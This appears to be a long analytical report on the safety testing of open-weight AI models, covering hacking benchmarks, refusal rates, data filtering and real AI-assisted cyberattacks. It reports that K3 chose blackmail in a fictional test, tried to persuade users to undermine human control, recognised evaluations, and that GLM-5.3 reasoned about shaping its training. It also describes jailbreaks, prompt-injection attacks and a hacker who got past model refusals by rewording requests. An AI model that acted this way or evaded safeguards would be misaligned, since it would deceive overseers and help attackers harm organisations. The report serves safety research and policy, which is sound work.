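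In the simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The attack starts with reconnaissance, continues with stolen passwords and a compromised software supply chain, and ends with data theft. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3's average therefore doesn't mean it is about half as good as a model that finishes.

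K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit. If the rate is one in ten, someone who attacks ten similarly weak networks has a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one.

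CAISI and its British counterpart concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They warned against concluding more than this because the test's designers had deliberately built a route through the simulated network, nobody was defending it, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

The testers also ran fewer tests than usual, which they attributed to the way K3 was hosted. Moonshot hadn't published the weights yet, so the testers presumably had to use the model through someone else's service, where private test questions could leak. As a result, they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. They published nothing about biology.

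The testers had the filters around the American models switched off to measure their full ability, so the scores are for versions the public can't buy. This is the right way to find out how far K3 trails in skill, but it is misleading about which tool an attacker would choose. Someone using the public version of an American model has to get past its filters, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

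The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may also explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If it did, K3 would have learnt little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests for them. Nobody has tested this explanation. Even if it is correct, it offers little reassurance about later models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which is much better than K3 at exploiting flaws, by letting it practise on security tasks in simulated environments, and that method doesn't require a closed model's answers.

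### What an early test can change

No rule required anyone to test K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Testers were able to do so because they worked quickly and Moonshot had put the model on sale 11 days earlier. CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models came out weeks after the weights became public.

| Model | Weights public | Government results | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Published 12 December 2025 | 36 days after |
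| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Completed 8 July 2026 | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Published 23 July 2026 | 4 days before |

The older reports were narrower in some ways. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The agency published no results on whether the model would refuse to help with an attack.

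The K3 assessment gave defenders four days' notice of the threat they would face. Its findings were fairly good news for browser makers and worse for small companies with poorly maintained networks. If K3 had matched the best American models, officials might have urged companies to patch immediately, or asked Moonshot to delay the release and Hugging Face not to host the files, without being able to require it.

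The assessment could not fix K3's weak safeguards, because Moonshot could hardly have retrained and retested such a large model in four days, and people who downloaded it could have removed any new refusals. The testers also lacked the model's weights, so they couldn't retrain K3 to see how much more dangerous someone else might make it.

In July, AISI said it intended to run its usual hacking tests on K3 once the weights were released. Its blog listed no such tests by 26 October, although it did list a September study of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model. AISI may have tested K3 without publishing the results. It was also changing its security after agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

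The blog listed no test of Kimi K3.1 Pro either, but that model had been available for only three days. K3's results are a poor guide to K3.1 Pro, which did far better on Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws. CAISI had stopped publishing research by early November and was badly placed to provide the missing test. Amazon released Ergo and its weights on the same day, without the interval K3 had, so anyone who wanted to test Ergo beforehand would have needed Amazon's cooperation.

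### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is more thorough than the K3 assessment. The agency downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that the setup worked. It then tested how well the model could hack, whether it would help with misuse, and how well it resisted attackers who tried to take control of it.

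GLM-5.2 was clearly less capable than three American models. The second row of the table covers 285 difficult puzzles that require breaking into a program to retrieve hidden text.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Security puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The ExploitBench score is three points lower than the one in the K3 assessment, which came out two weeks after CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 report. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software and limited each attempt to 300 messages. Such differences in setup can easily move a score by a few points, so small gaps between models from different reports mean little.

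CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. When a jailbreak had an effect, it often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, the model never refused, even though a working attack on a browser is much more useful to a criminal than most answers to a question.

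CAISI explains this by saying that the ExploitBench tasks don't sound malicious. Security engineers do the same work to prove that a flaw is serious. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work it involves, and an attacker can leave the purpose out. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly ones about working out what a compiled program does, but complied after being asked again a few times.

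GLM-5.2 fully answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence of weak refusals, but they don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. None of 31 public attacks worked. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks suited to a particular model, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This resistance is important to businesses whose agents read customers' emails. Users have good reason to keep it because it protects them, whereas malicious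 users want to remove refusals, which protect other people.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found even less resistance to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. The hacking result agrees with CAISI's finding that the model cooperates when the work has no openly malicious label. CAISI did see some refusals in biology, but the two testers used different questions.

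Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI avoids this problem because it can test American models with their outer filters disabled, which ordinary testers can't arrange. An independent tester may therefore fully measure an open-weight model's abilities but only partly measure those of the closed model it wants to compare. Not all closed models refuse as strongly as Opus. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the two companies can patch them.

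Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 faster than either government. Within about nine days of its release, they had found it level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found a clear gap, but it mostly tested exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Graphistry's result is probably more useful to a defender choosing a model to investigate break-ins, while CAISI's is more useful to an official worried about new attacks.

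### When the service and the weights behave differently

A pre-release test run through a developer's own service may measure the developer's filters as much as the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the released weights at Together, an American host that added no filter. The model also reasoned step by step before answering on Moonshot's service, but this reasoning was turned off at Together.

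| Measure | Moonshot's service | Released weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests refused or blocked | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused or blocked | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Agarwal attributes the difference in the first row to Moonshot's filter, which returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests. The other differences are harder to explain because the two versions differed in both filtering and reasoning. Separating those effects would require running the released weights with reasoning turned on. Agarwal worked alone and ran each scenario only 100 times, and Moonshot hadn't replied when the audit came out. The exact numbers may not hold up, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

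The biology results show how this could mislead a reviewer. Moonshot's filter returned nothing for 93% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so anyone who tested K3 only through that service would have learnt almost nothing about its knowledge of the subject. Agarwal reports that K3 actually answered 88.9% correctly, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.7% and OpenAI's much older GPT-4o at 85%. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from having laboratory skill, and by this measure K3 added little to what DeepSeek had already made available.

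K3 was also unremarkable on a fixed set of attempts to talk models into giving harmful answers. It scored 0.048, where lower is safer, compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o, 0.032 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

K3 also tended to recognise that it was being tested. Agarwal read 100 of its responses by hand, and all of them described the scenario as an evaluation. Of these, 53 named Anthropic and 42 named the published experiment that the scenario came from. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use, which makes good results hard to trust. Recognition didn't reliably lead to good behaviour here, though. With the released weights, K3 identified the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of runs.

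### What developers publish at release

Outside tests matter more when developers publish little about safety themselves. According to CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web reports that the company also published no safety framework for the model. Z.ai did publish scores for coding, science and mathematics.

Z.ai was more forthcoming two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Z.ai also published the model's hacking scores and opened a website for disclosing security flaws, where it said its models had found more than 2,400, over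 1,000 of them critical or serious. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after release.

Those disclosures are useful, but most also advertise the product. A high hacking score helps defenders anticipate what the model can do, and it shows customers that Z.ai has caught up. Anyone making a safety decision also needs a comparison with the models people can already download and an estimate of what the new model could do after someone has tampered with it.

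Moonshot published hacking scores for both K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's open alternative, but outsiders have to trust these in-house results. Amazon left testing and safeguards to the customers who host or retrain Ergo. This makes sense when a company is adapting Ergo to its own business and knows best how it will use the model, but it does nothing to stop a customer who wants to misuse it.

OpenAI went furthest in estimating the effect of tampering. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the larger of its two open-weight models the way an attacker might, then tested it for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its own safety framework. It also found that at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI ran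 the tests and set the threshold itself, but it was right to test a modified version, because anyone can change an open-weight model.

### Testing without permission

Open weights make outside testing much easier. A researcher who wants to study a closed model has to use it on the developer's terms, and the developer may mistake the research for an attack. After Agarwal sent the audit's biology questions to OpenAI's models, OpenAI revoked the access key, citing prohibited biological use. Moonshot couldn't have cut off the audit's access to K3, because other hosts already had the weights.

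Testers can also keep their questions secret by running a model themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a self-hosted copy that ranged from short technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short problems. Since the weights don't change, another team can repeat a test on the same model months later.

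Some research goes beyond measuring scores. An AISI team studies how models work internally, and part of its work requires access to weights. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which reported that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals, by leading a model to behave well in training so that nobody corrects it. Developers have an interest in finding such behavior but also have reasons not to disclose it. Apollo didn't need Z.ai's permission to study the model.

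Cost is now often a bigger obstacle to outside testing than permission. K3 needs at least eight large machines, which most university groups can't afford, and Agarwal paid a host to run it. Outsiders also lack the training data, so they may be unable to trace the cause of a model's strange behavior or confirm a suspicion that it has seen a test before.

### What a test can't say about derivatives

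CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to help, which a tester can allow for by assuming it will never refuse, but new skills are harder to allow for.

GLM-5.3 is a derivative of GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai kept the same design and improved the model solely through further training on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. CAISI had completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The assessment was accurate for GLM-5.2, but within six weeks it was badly out of date about what further training could achieve with that model's weights.

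Z.ai wanted to make the model better at finding flaws, and the article says the company didn't intend such a large gain in exploiting them. A developer adapting an open-weight model for ordinary security work could also improve its ability to exploit flaws more than intended, and might not run the test that would reveal this.

Few organisations could repeat what Z.ai did. Z.ai had the computing power, the training methods and staff who knew the model, and it used AI agents to build many of the practice tasks. But anyone could download GLM-5.2, and its MIT licence places almost no limits on how people use it. A well-funded company or government could therefore have attempted the same training without telling anyone.

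Retraining a model before release, as OpenAI did, reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because the test shows only what a skilled team could get out of the weights with the methods and computing power of the time. Training methods keep improving, and people can apply new ones to weights they downloaded years before.

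## Experiments on safeguards that remain after release

People who hold a model's weights can remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. Before releasing the weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model could become if altered, and can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate data filtering and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight models, though they call their ratings best guesses.

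### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and released it in August. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually measured how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and was still as good at general science questions as the original. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

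The test assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialised training data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI compared the altered model with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared the altered model's biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

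| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that papers rarely record | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
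| Fixing problems in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The released version scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer, which shows why OpenAI altered the model first. The altered version scored higher on them than OpenAI's estimate for human experts, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

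Extra training helped much less with hacking. gpt-oss was trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging how long things would take, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking results only with o3's, so the test didn't measure whether gpt-oss would help attackers more than other downloadable models did.

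OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open-weight models but wouldn't significantly advance it, which contributed to the decision to release the model. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because OpenAI didn't give them the same extra training. But it may also have understated what an attacker could achieve, since the practice material was limited and the model had only basic tools.

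Later models suggest that the hacking result doesn't apply generally. Wallace and colleagues thought extra security training did little because gpt-oss already had so much training in using tools and completing tasks. Yet a year later, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through further training alone.

Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations, and only OpenAI reported testing an altered version of its model. The others may have run such tests without publishing them.

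### Whether only the added risk matters

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on whether doing so would significantly advance the biological capability of open models. The answer depends on what other companies have already released.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this makes the standard shift over time. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Each release raises the level against which the next developer can compare its model. If five developers in turn each release a model four points better than the best one available, none of them takes a large step, but attackers end up with a model 20 points better than before.

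The reply is that withholding a model prevents little harm when attackers can already download one that is nearly as good. OpenAI couldn't recall DeepSeek R1, so keeping gpt-oss private would have denied attackers only gpt-oss's advantage over R1, while denying everyone else a useful tool. This is a good argument about a single release, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what happens over many releases.

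Wallace and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't lead to a dangerous model. OpenAI's High level is an absolute limit, but it works only if OpenAI doesn't raise it when a model gets close, and outsiders can't stop it from doing so. SecureBio helped test gpt-oss and METR gave feedback, but OpenAI made the decision itself.

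Wallace and colleagues also think that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A worst-case test would then give a developer a reason not to release the model. To release it safely, the developer would need a safeguard that still works after someone alters the weights.

### Leaving biological knowledge out of training

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give an attacker knowledge the model never learned, so the attacker has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving knowledge out of training works as a safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtering out material related to biological threats for some models but not others.

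The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms common in writing about dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the ones it judged harmless, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

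The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well on this test without knowing much biology. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model. In the other, the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

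Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim the same for biology, and they deliberately set the filter to remove too much rather than too little. A company that wants a model for medical research might therefore find a filtered one less useful.

The effect of filtering lasted much longer than earlier safeguards did. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack safeguards added after the main training, even the best last only several hundred steps of further training. In each step, the model adjusts its weights after processing a small batch of text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of training on the missing subject. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary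 encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the safeguards added after the main training. This would help users who might otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip per hour. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, but an attacker could choose a smaller one. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since creating the WMDP test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big an obstacle this would be. The filter removed documents from a public collection of web text, so a patient attacker could look for similar ones.

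Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An AI agent can search the web for such material itself, and a prompt to Kimi K3.1 Pro can hold several textbooks.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for the information doesn't gain much from a model that can also search for it. But experts are better than novices at finding and understanding technical material, and a model that has technical knowledge may have a similar advantage over one that lacks it. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

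Another safeguard, circuit breaking, partly made up for this weakness. It disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so the model struggles to use a passage about it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but none of the safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given a helpful passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this didn't work and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material.

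OpenAI had much less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. But gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that was about equally good at general tasks and hadn't had its biology text halved. This suggests the reduction didn't work. Half of a collection may be enough for a large model to learn the subject.

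The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also about 400 times smaller than K3, and weaker than other open models of their size. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an experiment. So the study is good evidence that filtering can keep specific facts out of a small model, but a developer of a near-frontier model would have to repeat the experiment at that scale.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

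Moonshot has published a rare comparison of a near-frontier model with and without filtering. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both for the open-weight release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

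The hacking test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to build an attack that could run any code on the target machine. The cuts lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for K3, so they undid about a sixth of the improvement:

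share of the gain undone = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%.

This may understate the effect, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. On the odds-based scale that CAISI uses for its capability estimates, the filter undid about 27% of the gain, so the released model kept most of the improvement by either measure.

The difference may also be partly luck. The published scores exactly fit a test with 21 tasks, of which the uncut version would have solved 19, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 18 (85.7%), the released model 17 and K3 7. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit too, but if there were only 21, the released model solved just two fewer tasks than the uncut version. DeepSeek's model would then be one task ahead of the released model and one behind the uncut version, which is too little to establish which is better at hacking. The improvement over K3 is much too large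 to be luck.

General coding skill probably explains why so much of the hacking ability remained. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program handles data, and write, run and revise code of its own, as programmers do when they fix bugs. OpenAI's experiment supports this explanation, because gpt-oss usually failed at hacking because it planned and used tools poorly, and ordinary coding practice can improve both skills. Moonshot's test also gave the model the code and a hint, so it could work out much of what it needed without having memorised anything about the flaw.

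Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, and most users never need them. Removing hacking skill as thoroughly might have required Moonshot to cut material that teaches debugging or how operating systems work, which would have given customers a worse coding model. Defenders would lose something too, because open models, Moonshot argues, help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

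Maier reports that Moonshot also justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a looser standard than comparing it with other downloadable models, because a closed model's developer can still filter requests and ban customers.

Moonshot's comparison also applies only to the model as released. Someone could train K3.1 Pro on security tasks like those Moonshot left out. Since the model already has most of the necessary skill, this might take far less work than teaching biology to one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would better show how quickly the missing ability could return.

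### Technical problems a reviewer would need solved

In March 2026, before Moonshot's experiment, Casper and colleagues published a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* listing 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer. In it, they asked whether filtering can separate attacking skills from defensive ones.

| Area | Open problems |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter other languages, images and data for larger models; how dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data |
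| Training methods | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Testing | How to build standard tests of altered models; which alterations to include; how to find the most effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Gradual release | How to keep part of a model secret while users run the rest; how to make this fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict use |
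| Tracing models | How to mark weights so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

A reviewer does not need most of the training methods, because it can assume that an attacker will remove all of the model's refusals, and it can measure what the model can do without them. It also does not need proof of how a developer filtered its data if it can test the result directly. Such proofs currently take too much computing power for large models.

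The first three testing problems are the most urgent for a review before release. Researchers have mostly studied further training, but people also compress models and merge them with others. A safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail against another, and testing every combination would be impractical. Until testers agree on a standard set of attacks, a developer can make a model look safe by choosing weak ones.

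Testers also need to agree on what kind of attacker to assume. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. OpenAI specified skill and money for gpt-oss but not time. Time is especially important for open weights because an attacker can keep them indefinitely.

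A reviewer tracking a model after release would also need to test altered versions in bulk and identify where they came from. Researchers can already check fairly easily whether two models are related, but tracing every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. These methods also don't work for models made by merging several others.

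## Field reports: attacks and defence with downloadable models

In the autumn of 2026, security agencies and companies began to describe real attacks in which criminals and state-backed groups used AI models, some open-weight. These reports provide evidence of actual harm, which laboratory tests cannot. But they rarely identify the model an attacker used or how the attacker got access to it.

### What officials reported

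In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that break an attacker's goal into steps, use an AI model to carry them out, and adjust when something fails. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as attributing attackers' lower costs to the wide availability of these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers sell access to models without the developer's permission, and those models may be closed. The quoted explanation doesn't indicate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

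The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". Organisations that neglect those basics remain vulnerable. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, cost and persistence. A framework can search exhaustively and attack many targets at once, so it may find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

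A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean that attacks overall have risen. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Even then, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC reported its marked rise three weeks later. Incident reports may have taken time to arrive, or some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Only totals for all attacks, with and without AI, could distinguish these explanations.

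The American warnings are mostly about ARTEX, a framework that its developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX is open-source attack software that users must connect to an AI model. On 5 December, the FBI reported in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential executive order requires it, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

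CISA, the American agency that helps protect government networks and infrastructure, had reported earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks. It thought the frameworks changed the pace of attacks but not the techniques. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that CISA gave no count and didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. Humans still chose the targets in the campaigns documented so far.

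Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX after compromising ConnectWise, a software supplier. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas in which organisations keep their accounts and data. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked another Chinese group to a campaign against more than 200 organisations and found that the attackers planted malware at nine of them. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

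These were serious attacks, but not all the reports are independent. An FBI alert of 13 November includes the same ConnectWise figures that Microsoft had published three weeks earlier.

### Which models the attackers used

JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints that alert, which contains the most direct evidence about open-weight models. Analysis of ARTEX installations under attackers' control showed that Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of abilities, relatively low cost, and lack of visible guardrails when a user describes the work as penetration testing (an authorised test attack). At least one model in the Flash family, V4.1-Flash, has open weights.

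Attackers can use an open-weight model without downloading it. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to "external LLM providers", so many attackers may have bought access from DeepSeek or another host. If they bought it from DeepSeek, the immediate problem was a cheap service with weak safeguards, and the attacks could have happened even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. If they used another host, free release mattered, because the host could sell the model only once DeepSeek had published it. Either company could have banned these customers, but neither could have cut off attackers who ran the model themselves.

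The FBI also puts "open-source or Chinese-origin" models into one group, which includes Grok, made by the American company xAI. The effects of free release depend on whether anyone can download a model, not on where it comes from, and this grouping combines the two.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon recorded attackers using ARTEX to search for the keys that companies' AI applications use to reach model providers. A thief with such a key could use a closed model at the victim's expense, and the developer's records would show the activity under the victim's account. Stolen keys probably also supply the resellers the NCSC mentioned.

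Closed models can be useful to criminals even without stolen accounts. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The hacker often gave vague, unskilled instructions and said the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got past all of them by using milder wording. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 running on a local machine. That is plausible, but Uren doesn't report anyone doing it.

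Anthropic's more recent tests suggest that the best closed safeguards are considerably stronger than open ones. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against safeguarded Claude models. But these were simulated tests by a competitor of GLM's developer, and the hacker's 1,000 sessions are better evidence of how Opus 4.5's safeguards performed against a real criminal.

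### Why attribution is weak

When criminals misuse a closed model, its developer can search its records, ban the accounts and publish a report, but developers have no record of how people use models they host themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid this monitoring. Axios likewise says in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that open-weight models give attackers more options outside monitored services.

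Published cases will therefore over-represent closed models. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 run open-weight models on their own machines. If developers catch and report 20 of the first group, and police recover the computers of two of the second, 20 of the 22 published cases (91%) will involve closed models, even though equal numbers of attackers used each kind.

Victims can't easily correct this. They may see from their logs that requests arrived too quickly for a human to have typed them, and the FBI has published signs for recognising ARTEX. But ARTEX works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and other models, so victims who recognise it still can't tell which model the attacker used.

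Other kinds of data could help, though each has gaps of its own.

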